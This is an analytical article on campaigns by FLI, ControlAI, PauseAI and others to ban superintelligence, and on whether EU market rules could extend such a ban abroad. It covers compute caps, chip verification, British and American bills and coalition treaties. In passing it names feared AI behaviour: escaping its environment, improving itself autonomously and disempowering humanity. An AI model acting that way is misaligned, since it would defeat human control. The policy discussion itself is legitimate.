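# Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence and the European Union as a place to enact one

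## The call for a prohibition and the idea of a Brussels effect

Superintelligence is an artificial intelligence, not yet built, that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially every cognitive task. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build one. Since 2024 a group of organisations has campaigned for laws that forbid it, because they think nobody knows how to keep such a system under control. The leading laboratories are in the United States and China, and neither country has passed a ban. The European Union has no comparable laboratory, but it has about 450 million consumers, and foreign companies have often ended up following its market rules worldwide. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect. It is unclear whether a European ban on superintelligence would have this effect on companies in California, partly because the campaigners want to forbid building the system,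 which happens before there is a product to sell.

The two best-known campaigners are the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and ControlAI. FLI, the older, is a Californian nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. It has more than 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe, according to its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Two of its co-founders lead it, the MIT professor Max Tegmark as chair and the physicist Anthony Aguirre as president and chief executive. ControlAI wrote "A Narrow Path", a 2024 plan for preventing superintelligence, and now drafts national bills. Both organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of principles that trade unions and religious groups also support.

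### One sentence, two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Its signatories want the ban to stay in force until scientists broadly agree that developers will do the work "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Apart from this demand, the text has only a short preamble, which describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release, Chase Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (reposted 2026), instead says "most cognitive tasks", a lower bar that a system could clear much sooner.

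The ban would cover development, so a company that trained a superintelligence would be in breach even if it kept the system on its own servers and never sold access to it. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) had argued that it is too late to decide whether a system is safe after building it, because a developer that has built a system at great cost is under enormous pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal it.

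The ban could be lifted only if both conditions were met, but neither is defined. The statement does not specify which scientists count, how many of them make a consensus, or whether the public that has to agree is American, European, or global. Neither the sentence nor the preamble specifies which legislature should pass the prohibition, which agency should enforce it, or how an inspector would discover that a laboratory had broken it. Neither mentions the EU or any other jurisdiction.

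An earlier FLI letter, of March 2023, made a more concrete request. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* records 31,810 signatures on it. The 2025 statement instead calls for a law, with no end date, against a kind of system that does not exist, so ordinary AI products could carry on as before. The declaration of March 2026, reprinted in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the call for a prohibition with the same two conditions and adds that nobody should design AI systems able to improve themselves autonomously.

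### The signatories and the poll

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The AI scientists include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. The former American officials include Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The right-wing American media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed, as did the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the musician Grimes. There are fewer Europeans: the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti and the British actor Stephen Fry.

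The signatories do not all want the same thing. In a November 2025 debate, which Liron Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark described conversations with many of the first signatories. He said Mullen and others in national security feared losing control of the systems, Bannon worried that workers would be left dependent on handouts, and the faith leaders spoke of human dignity. Russell denied that the statement was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Signatories with such different aims could agree on a sentence, but it is unclear whether they would stay united over a bill.

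On launch day, The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signatories, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was advertising over 15,000 before the day was out. FLI's newsletter for that month, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gave a total close to 65,000. Growth then slowed sharply, and the statement's own page showed 71,390 in late July 2026, including 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. An undated FLI index of open letters gives 134,015, without a breakdown. Either the total nearly doubled after July or the two pages count different things.

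FLI released a poll alongside the statement. Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that respondents first read a text describing "superhuman AI" as far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The text added that many researchers expect it to follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and mentioned the controversy over building it. Asked how its development should proceed, 64% chose one of two cautious answers. Thirty per cent thought nobody should ever develop it, and the rest wanted to wait for proof of safety and control. Another 16% were content with development under current conditions.

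A solid majority of Americans therefore supports something like the statement. Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence is an exaggeration. The figure seems to come from subtracting the 5% who, in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), wanted development "as quickly as possible", so it also counts people who were undecided or would leave the matter to business. The pollster asked no Europeans, so the poll doesn't show whether there is "public buy-in" in the EU.

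### Is it too vague to enforce?

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and is now at the Foundation for American Innovation, opposed a ban in Shapira's debate. Ball argued that a ban has to be a statute, and a statute has to define what it bans. Ball expected that by about 2030 there would be a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, writes better code and legal arguments than anyone alive, and speeds up AI research. Ball did not think such a system need be dangerous, but most definitions of superintelligence would cover it. Ball also saw a difficulty in the first condition, because researchers have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it is safe. Under a ban, only some licensed group could do so, and it would hold a monopoly, perhaps a worldwide one.

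Tegmark gave two replies, which are in tension. One was that the vagueness "was not a bug, but a feature". He argued that campaigners against child pornography built a consensus that there should be a law before settling the age at which childhood ends, and experts then worked out the wording. This seems right about how laws come about, but in saying it Tegmark concedes that the statement is not a policy.

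The other reply was that no definition is needed. Tegmark would set up an equivalent for AI of the Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator that approves medicines. Companies would have to prove to independent experts that a powerful system will not, for example, help terrorists build a bioweapon or overthrow the government. After thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug, caused severe birth defects, the sensible remedy was to require trials that look for every kind of harm, because a rule against drugs that damage babies' limbs would have missed the next disaster. Ball answered that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban, and that unions and other threatened interests would use it to block harmless systems that eliminate jobs. Ball also remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself.

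Of the rules Tegmark said would be a welcome start, the lightest would require a company to make a safety case before launching a system. A market regulator such as the EU can demand this because the launch takes place in its market. But the rule would not apply to a laboratory that develops a system without launching it, and the statement calling for a prohibition was meant to stop that laboratory too. Tegmark also cited nuclear reactors, which need permission before construction begins. That analogy fits the statement much better, but the permission has to come from a state with power over the site.

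### What Aguirre would put behind the ban

Aguirre had worked out an enforcement scheme seven months before the statement, in *Keep the Future Human*, a personal essay that Aguirre describes as compatible with FLI's position. The scheme's central tool is computing power, or compute. In the chapter *How to not build AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI across all domains), Aguirre observes that moving software across borders costs nothing, but the specialised chips behind advanced AI are expensive, countable and made by very few firms. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of them.

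Governments would therefore cap compute. No model could use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations in total or run faster than 10^20 operations a second. No system had reached the first limit when the essay appeared. Reporting would be required from 10^25 operations for training or 10^18 operations a second for running a model. The second figure is roughly the speed of a thousand Nvidia H100 chips. The chips themselves would help to enforce the limits. They can carry a secret key and stop working unless their licence is renewed. Their location can also be checked by timing their signed replies to a station's message. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies quickly enough must be near the station.

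Liability and licensing rules would supplement the caps. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would be liable for any harm the systems cause, even without proof of fault, and executives could face criminal charges. A developer could avoid the stricter rules by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

Aguirre acknowledges that a cap on compute has a weakness, because compute is only a proxy for capability. Better algorithms achieve the same performance with fewer operations, so the cap would have to keep falling and might eventually become irrelevant.

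Aguirre writes that a ban on development in one country does little, because developers can generally get round it by moving. In the sequence set out in the essay's *Appendixes*, the US government first asks every company that is based in the US, does business there or uses American-made chips to halt training runs above the cap. It then brings in registration and chip controls within about a year. Next, the US, China and any other country with advanced chip manufacturing negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries that stay out lose access to high-end chips.

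The EU has no role in that sequence. Foreign companies would have to comply, but because they do business in the US, not because of any European rule. The closest the plan comes to a European asset is the Dutch company ASML, which Aguirre mentions only as evidence that the supply chain is narrow. The table of safety tiers does leave some room for Europe, since deploying a risky model would require approval from authorities wherever people can use it. Approval to train the most dangerous permitted kind would come from the state with jurisdiction over the developer. In a footnote, Aguirre credits the EU's AI Act of 2024 with some reduction in risk but finds its enforcement over US firms weak, and objects that it can keep superintelligence from being deployed in the EU but does not prevent anyone from developing it.

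By the autumn of 2026, FLI's leaders had expanded their demands and were addressing them to more governments. During the UN General Assembly, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, urged every country to introduce licensing and liability, to halt work on recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself or builds its own successors), and to shut companies out of its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. Four days later, FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, called on countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once and to fund hardware verification for a future deal that includes the US and China. The EU plainly has the power to exclude companies from its market, but neither Aguirre nor Brakel singled it out as the place to do so.

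### How EU rules travel

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argued that the EU spreads its standards abroad by regulating its own market, without treaties, international bodies or anyone else's cooperation. Maria Patrin (2021), reviewing Bradford's later book in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, recalls travelling regularly to Japan as a consultant to brief manufacturers on new EU legislation, and realising only afterwards that this was an example of the effect.

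Bradford distinguishes two versions of the Brussels effect. In the *de facto* version, companies adopt an EU rule worldwide because it suits them, and no other government has to act. For example, a 2022 EU law required new phones sold in the EU to have a USB-C port by the end of 2024, and in 2023 Apple put one on its new iPhones everywhere, including in countries with no such law.

This happens only under five conditions:

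- The market has to be so large that leaving it would cost a company more than obeying.
- The regulator needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish those who ignore them.
- The rules have to be strict, since a company that meets the strictest standard will usually satisfy laxer ones as well.
- The target of the rules must be unable to move away easily. Phone buyers in Lyon will not emigrate to avoid a rule about sockets, but capital can leave for a more lenient jurisdiction, so the EU has had more success abroad with consumer and environmental rules than a financial regulator could expect.
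- Splitting the product by region has to be costly. If Apple could have made a separate European iPhone for next to nothing, it might have kept its old socket everywhere else.

Aguirre's remark that developers can dodge a local ban by moving is, in Bradford's terms, a doubt about the fourth condition.

In the *de jure* version, other states copy the EU's rules into their own law. Data privacy is the standard example, and even critics accept that the copying took place. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, cites a study that found strong signs of non-European countries adopting European privacy standards as their governments tried to keep access to the EU market and political favour. ITIF regards this as coercion. The *de jure* route is attractive for a ban on superintelligence because a state that copied an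 EU prohibition would bind the laboratories on its own soil, even if they sold nothing in Europe. But none of the countries that ITIF lists as having adopted the privacy standards, which include Colombia, South Korea and Bermuda, is home to a leading laboratory.

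## How ControlAI expects national bans to reach foreign laboratories

ControlAI also hopes that one country's law will lead to another's, but its strategy starts in national parliaments rather than in Brussels. In its plan, countries first ban superintelligence within their borders. Enough of them then sign a treaty, and the members put pressure on governments that stay out. So far ControlAI has worked mostly on the national bans. These would have little effect on a laboratory in California until the treaty existed, unless Congress passed a ban.

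### The 2024 plan

*A Narrow Path* proposes three phases to keep the world free of superintelligence for at least 20 years. In Phase 0, countries immediately pass laws and set up regulators. Phase 1 adds international institutions so that neither rivalry between states nor a rogue developer can undo those measures. In Phase 2, scientists use the time gained to learn how to measure intelligence and how to build powerful AI that stays under human control. The plan also includes GUARD, a joint international AI project. One reader's comment compared the core idea to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, which is close to the monopoly that Dean Ball warned of in the debate with Tegmark.

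The authors expect Phase 0, if countries carry it out correctly, to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. This can only work if the US and China are among those countries, because a Canadian law has no force in Texas. The authors' summary of the plan does not explain how to persuade those two countries, and it does not mention the EU or market access.

ControlAI also wrote a brief that any government could adopt, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The EU comes up once, among the 28 governments that agreed at Bletchley Park in 2023 to intervene against severe AI risks. Under the brief, each country would turn its AI safety institute, a state body that studies advanced models, into an independent regulator with four prohibitions to enforce:

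- No AI may surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- Nobody may develop or deploy an AI without a safety case, meaning a robust argument that it will not use the capabilities of concern.
- No AI may be able to escape its environment. The regulator can also forbid access to outside systems that the developer has authorised.
- No AI may improve or develop other AI systems.

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes, among other national policies, that before running an AI, a company must demonstrate that the AI will not use forbidden capabilities. Laboratories would therefore need a safety case even for private internal use, which a rule about product launches would not cover.

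The regulator would also issue licences. A developer would need one to train a model using more than 10^25 operations, the level at which Aguirre would only require a report. Data centres and cloud companies would need one above 10^17 operations a second, roughly the speed of a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need one too, but the regulator would grant it automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable.

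These thresholds share the weakness that Aguirre admitted in a cap on compute. One of the plan's first readers objected that monitoring large data centres does little to stop better algorithms, and later evidence supports the objection. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today with only 10^25 about 15 months later, and would not need a licence.

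Under the proposal in ControlAI's brief, a board would define the thresholds and could adapt them as AI develops, and the prohibitions would also apply to models below the thresholds. The law would therefore still apply, but it would become harder to enforce, because a regulator can easily find a huge data centre but may never notice a developer who needs no licence.

One reader thought the ban on AI that improves other AI would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The authors replied that they had narrowed the ban to "found systems", meaning those produced by mathematical optimisation rather than coded by people. Another reader pointed out that this describes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system today. The definition exempts ordinary software but does not ease the restriction on AI companies.

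### Briefing lawmakers one by one

The Direct Institutional Plan (2025) sets out ControlAI's method for getting such laws passed. Campaigners design policies against superintelligence and its precursors, then inform everyone who matters in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and ask them to take a position. Anyone can join without ControlAI's permission. ControlAI accepts that countries must ultimately enforce international rules, but argues that individual countries must first legislate at home and then build pressure for a treaty.

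The following campaign figures are ControlAI's own. In a British pilot, it won over more than 20 parliamentarians in under three months, over a third of those it briefed. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, reported that by January 2026 it had won over more than 110, about half of those briefed, with a total staff of fewer than 15. By March, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. In Canada and Germany, where it had one employee each, the number of lawmakers briefed rose from about 50 to over 100 in two months.

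By July, the British campaign had more than 125 supporters, according to Fortune (2026). They had agreed that superintelligence is a threat to national and global security, which is a weaker position than supporting a ban. In September, ControlAI published a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a prohibition, and just over 70 of the well over a thousand MPs and peers signed it. The success rate of one in two may not hold for other politicians, since those who accept a meeting about human extinction are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email.

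Still, this is fast progress for a small organisation on a subject many of these politicians had never heard of. But most of them are in countries whose laws do not govern what OpenAI or Anthropic do in the United States.

### The British bill

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported that ControlAI had drafted the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement.

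ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the text it published before the bill was introduced, defines superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to neutralise, displace or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This partly answers Ball's objection that any definition would also cover harmless systems. A program that solved every open problem in mathematics but lacked these abilities would be legal. The drawback is that a court would have to decide whether a system could overpower the army, and testing this directly would be dangerous.

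The draft therefore relies heavily on its rules on precursors. The Home Secretary would have to regulate computing power and could make its suppliers keep a register of customers. Developers would have to take precautions against their models becoming materially better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, or developing dangerous technology such as weapons. If a model did become materially better at one of these, the law would presume that its developer had run a substantial risk of building a superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had unreasonably disregarded the risk. Automating AI research would be a crime in itself. The draft contains no compute threshold, so whoever writes the regulations would have to deal with the problem of outdated numbers.

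An individual who built a superintelligence or automated AI research could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines if it continued. The court would also order the model and its hardware destroyed, unless investigators needed them as evidence.

Fines on worldwide turnover resemble those in EU law, which the EU has used to make American companies pay attention. But under the British draft, an offence takes place only if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps happens in the UK, so work that a company does wholly abroad is not a crime. Google DeepMind, which Google owns but runs from London, would clearly be covered. OpenAI would not be if it trained a superintelligence in Texas with American staff, however many British customers it had. The draft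 does not shut a company out of the British market for what it develops elsewhere, or stop it from moving its research out of London, which is the usual way to avoid a national ban.

Outside the UK, the draft relies on diplomacy. The Home Secretary would have to seek a worldwide prohibition by treaty and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year. The treaty should allow its members to adopt "measures to induce the accession of non-parties", which the draft does not list. The draft names the governments of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as ones to consult. The EU would come under "such other states and such international organisations" as the Home Secretary thinks fit. The government would also need plans for responding if someone develops a superintelligence abroad, which the armed forces and intelligence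 services would help carry out.

Bills like Sobel's rarely become law, because backbenchers get little parliamentary time. The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security. The letter to Burnham followed three days later. Its signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026). They wanted Britain to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to build "a coalition of the willing", and Sobel has also argued for early talks. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government presented itself as a global leader on AI regulation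 but was struggling to agree how far the rules should go.

### The American bill

A ban in the US would bind most of the leading laboratories directly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill for one on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would prohibit superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. An individual who broke the prohibition could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", the loss of its legal existence. The bill would also commit the US to using agreements, allied coordination and export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere else.

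The bill's definition is much broader than the British one. It covers any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, but also any that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Some existing models arguably do that already, so Ball's objection applies fully. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

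It is unclear whether ControlAI contributed to the US bill. The organisation says it has written draft bills for both the UK and the US and is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. But the sponsors' summary doesn't mention ControlAI, and Out-Law, which covered both countries, credits it only with the British text.

### A treaty with or without the superpowers

In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, ControlAI writers Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new American data centres, partly because developers could still build dangerous AI elsewhere. They add that restricting AI development unilaterally would weaken the US economically and militarily. Much of this also applies to a national ban on superintelligence that no other country copies, so the strategy depends on the treaty.

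The most direct treaty would be one between the US and China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted one in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would have the two countries lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and forbids research toward superintelligence. Because members do not trust each other, they would track AI chips and verify how they are used. States could use sanctions and asset restrictions against anyone developing superintelligence. If these failed, the draft recognises a right to narrow cyber and military operations against the facilities, according to MIRI's *Summary*. A laboratory in California would have to comply because the US had signed, so the EU's market would hardly matter.

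Neither superpower has shown any willingness to sign such a treaty, so Amadori, Alfour, Behrens and Miotti wrote a paper on how middle powers could begin without them. They argue that a middle power can neither win the race to superintelligence nor talk the superpowers out of it. If it does nothing, it is left with what they call the "Vassal's Wager", in which it allies itself with one superpower and hopes that the winner will respect its sovereignty. Even this bet fails if that superpower loses control of its AI, which the ally can do almost nothing to prevent.

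The members of their coalition would accept limits and inspections for their own AI research, for which the authors suggest using the verification articles of MIRI's draft. Toward everyone else they would escalate together:

1. They restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
2. As a non-member's research becomes more dangerous, they tighten the export controls and then add targeted sanctions.
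3. They move on to broad embargoes and, finally, complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases they treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack, and members may claim a right of self-defence.

Each measure has its own red line, which outsiders know in advance. All members act at once, so that no single member faces a superpower's retaliation alone.

Market access is therefore one of the coalition's tools from the start. The paper's summary mentions neither the EU nor ASML, but the Dutch company's chipmaking machines are the obvious thing for a coalition with European members to withhold, and the EU is the obvious market to close. The coalition's import restrictions would depend on where a service comes from, so OpenAI could not regain access by changing its product if the US stayed outside the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the paper's precedents, similarly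 bars members from trading certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. This differs from the Brussels effect, in which a company can keep its customers by changing its product to meet an EU rule, and its government need not do anything.

Under the proposal, the agreement would take effect once its signatories have at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, no country would have to face the consequences of confronting a superpower. The EU could not activate the agreement alone, because it has a little under a fifth of world GDP at market exchange rates and about one in eighteen of the world's people. Together with India, it would just clear both thresholds.

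As the coalition grew, countries would lose more by staying out and gain more trade by joining. ControlAI hopes that at some point each superpower would see that it could badly hurt the other by joining, and that whichever held out would face the rest of the world alone. The argument depends on the coalition already being large and on there being enough time.

Time is the plan's weak point. One reader of the paper objected that leaders in Washington or Beijing who believe superintelligence is two to five years away will accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The US can also approach members one at a time and offer each good terms for leaving early. Export controls also become less effective as China learns to make its own advanced chips.

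One of the authors conceded much of this. The paper warns that even complete isolation may not deter a government that thinks total victory is within reach, which is why it includes self-defence. The author replied that economic measures might slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to take military deterrence more seriously. The first version of the proposal had no answer to pressure on individual members, though heavy penalties for leaving might help. Ultimately, the author wrote, members need a deep conviction that superintelligence is dangerous, because Washington could easily buy off a government with shallower motives but not one that expects to lose its independence even in the best outcome.

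This is a consistent answer, and it explains why ControlAI spends its time briefing backbenchers. It also makes the plan depend on force rather than trade. A threat by middle powers to attack data centres on American soil would be very hard to believe, and a government that doubts the threat will carry on building. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to do the opposite. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and thinks countries such as the UK, Japan and South Korea should help the US, using its need for their support against China as leverage. For a government that doubts the coalition will form, this is the easier choice, even though it looks a lot like the Vassal's Wager.

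The evidence on political will is not encouraging so far. ControlAI has campaigned longest and won the most supporters in Britain, but the British government has declined to ban superintelligence even at home. A domestic ban would do Britain far less harm than an embargo against the United States.

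## What the campaigners have done and said in the EU

ControlAI campaigned over an EU law before it drafted any bills of its own. In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the AI Act, the French, German and Italian governments proposed to leave foundation models (the large models behind chatbots, which the Act now calls general-purpose AI models) to codes of conduct written by their developers. ControlAI, which had launched that autumn, opposed the exemption. In December the negotiators agreed on binding duties for these models, with stricter ones for the most powerful. It is hard to say how much ControlAI contributed to this, because the Parliament's negotiators and many other organisations also opposed the exemption.

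This was a defence of the AI Act, not a request for a ban. The rules ControlAI wanted to keep make developers assess and reduce risks, but set no upper limit on a model's capabilities. By 2025 ControlAI had decided that these rules were not nearly enough. *How to Help*, its guide for supporters, grants that the EU is unusual in regulating general-purpose AI at all, but says the Act "contains no provisions that meaningfully prevent the development of superintelligence".

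Instead of asking the EU to add such provisions, ControlAI tells supporters to contact their own representatives. It names national AI safety institutes as the natural bodies to enforce new rules, although those institutes only give advice. The EU already had a body closer to the regulator ControlAI wants. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, set up an AI Office in 2024 to supervise general-purpose models.

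The guide also offers policy briefs tailored to what ControlAI considers key jurisdictions, and a general one for everywhere else. It is unclear whether the EU has its own brief. In the national briefs, ControlAI asks for a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, so it would presumably ask for the same in one for the EU. Anyone who finds more than five interested officials in an unlisted jurisdiction can ask ControlAI to add it to its list.

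### ControlAI goes to Berlin

Inside the EU, ControlAI has concentrated on Germany and its national parliament. In July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still listed Germany as ControlAI's only EU country. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany says that protecting Germans from superintelligence, "at home and abroad", must be a national security priority. It calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the technology but does not mention the EU.

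In April 2026, the German campaign's statement had only one named supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves. In the English version, ControlAI asked Canada to negotiate the regime and invited members of the House of Lords to sign, so it had evidently adapted the statement from its other campaigns in a hurry.

ControlAI's method suits Berlin or London better than Brussels because ControlAI needs a lawmaker who will introduce its draft bill, as Alex Sobel did in the House of Commons. A member of the European Parliament (MEP) cannot do this, since with few exceptions only the Commission can propose an EU law, and the Parliament can only ask it to. ControlAI also presents superintelligence as a threat to national security, which the EU treaties leave to the member states.

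A campaign in national capitals could still lead to an EU ban. Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) announces plans for a presence in every G7 country, which would take the group from Germany into France and Italy as well. These three countries have nearly half the EU's population, and their governments can block most EU laws if any fourth country joins them. The same three governments wanted the exemption in 2023. If ControlAI persuaded all three, a proposal for an EU ban would have a real chance.

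Miotti does not argue that EU market rules would bind companies abroad, and the argument does not appear in the report, *How to Help* or the German statement. The report instead relies on a coalition of countries, with inspections and sanctions, to reach foreign laboratories. ControlAI appears to regard Germany as one more government to persuade, and the EU plays little part in its campaign.

### The Future of Life Institute in Brussels

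FLI has worked on the AI Act for longer than ControlAI has existed. The Commission's first draft, of April 2021, sorted AI systems by intended purpose, so it was unclear how the Act would treat a model with no particular purpose. Starting that year, FLI argued that the Act should cover general-purpose systems, and in 2023 it too opposed the exemption for foundation models. Risto Uuk, who also co-founded an AI safety laboratory at the university KU Leuven, leads FLI's European policy team. FLI also runs a website and a newsletter about the Act.

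On that website, FLI has suggested that the AI Act could become a global standard, as the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, did. This is an argument from the Brussels effect, but FLI makes it for the Act as it stands, which, as Aguirre had objected, does not stop anyone from developing superintelligence. It therefore does not show that the effect would spread a ban to other countries.

Uuk came closest to asking the EU for a prohibition when responding to the September 2026 State of the Union address, the annual speech in which the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, sets out plans for the year. According to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026), Uuk found the speech "unusually direct" about AI that can hack, act autonomously or improve itself. Uuk said Brussels still lacked "clear red lines", outside testing of the strongest models, and a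 convincing plan for cases where nobody can show that people still control a system.

A red line in EU law would be some kind of prohibition. The AI Act already forbids a few practices, such as social scoring, and the EU could add to that list. But Uuk did not say where the lines should run, or whether they should forbid developing a system or only selling it. The demand for a plan concerns how Europe would react after somebody, probably in another country, had already built a system that may be uncontrollable. The EU could shut such a system out of its market, and later that month Aguirre urged all countries to be ready to do so. But the developer would already have done what the Statement on Superintelligence is meant to prevent.

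Other critics of the speech were more concerned about the EU's existing rules. Earlier in 2026 the EU had adopted the AI Omnibus, a law that eases parts of the AI Act. Uuk's three points did not depend on that change, but Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, told Soares and Jahangir it was ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails when the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry" to deregulate.

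### PauseAI's case for European leverage

PauseAI, a volunteer-based campaign group active in more than 14 countries, makes the fullest argument for European influence over American laboratories. On 23 February 2026 it met MEPs in Brussels, where its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, asked them to support a pause in developing superintelligence. Fournes called the AI Act important but said it "was not designed to address the existential risk" from the race to build superintelligence. Stuart Russell, who had signed FLI's statement, also spoke and warned that this might become "the biggest moral failure of government that ever occurred". About 100 people demonstrated outside the Parliament afterwards.

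A few days earlier, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had said that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. In PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, Fournes answers with two precedents. Other countries built the Paris climate agreement despite years of American resistance, and the GDPR changed how companies handle data around the world without American participation. Fournes concludes that once enough nations have a credible framework, it exerts a "gravitational pull" that reluctant powers cannot ignore forever, and that the framework should be ready when the American administration changes.

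Only the GDPR is an example of the Brussels effect. American companies followed it because they had European users, regardless of the US government's position. The Paris agreement is between governments, and it is a discouraging precedent because the United States had left it for the second time only weeks before Fournes spoke. Fournes's conclusion also depends on governments, since it is that the US will eventually join, not that OpenAI will obey a European rule in the meantime.

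Fournes told the MEPs that most researchers at the leading laboratories expect AI with all of a human's intellectual abilities in two to five years, between 2028 and 2031. The next American president takes office in January 2029. If the shorter estimates are right, that would be too late for a new administration to use the framework.

Fournes also argued that Europe has leverage it can use now, because ASML's chipmaking machines are European, and so are the precision optics inside them, which Carl Zeiss makes in Germany. "This is not leverage we need to create – it already exists," Fournes said. This seems to me an entirely different kind of power from the GDPR's.

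It works by restricting supply, so it would affect even a laboratory that sells nothing in Europe. It would also be slow, because American companies would keep the millions of chips they already have. The decision would lie largely with the Dutch and German governments, which issue the export licences.

The MEPs were sympathetic, according to PauseAI. Ondřej Kolář said that "something terrible might happen" unless governments regulate the pace of development. Saskia Bricmont saw political momentum "towards a moratorium", and Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, called loss of control a real threat. Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of the Parliament, thought the EU could still influence how the world governs AI. PauseAI does not report that any of these MEPs promised to seek an EU ban. Uuk, who attended for FLI, talked mainly about jobs but added, "Maybe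 we shouldn't be creating this risk in the first place."

In September 2025, Benifei had already signed a different request, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, as had the German Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks all governments to agree internationally, by the end of 2026, on things AI must never do or be allowed to do. An EU law would not satisfy it. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

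### How the EU has answered

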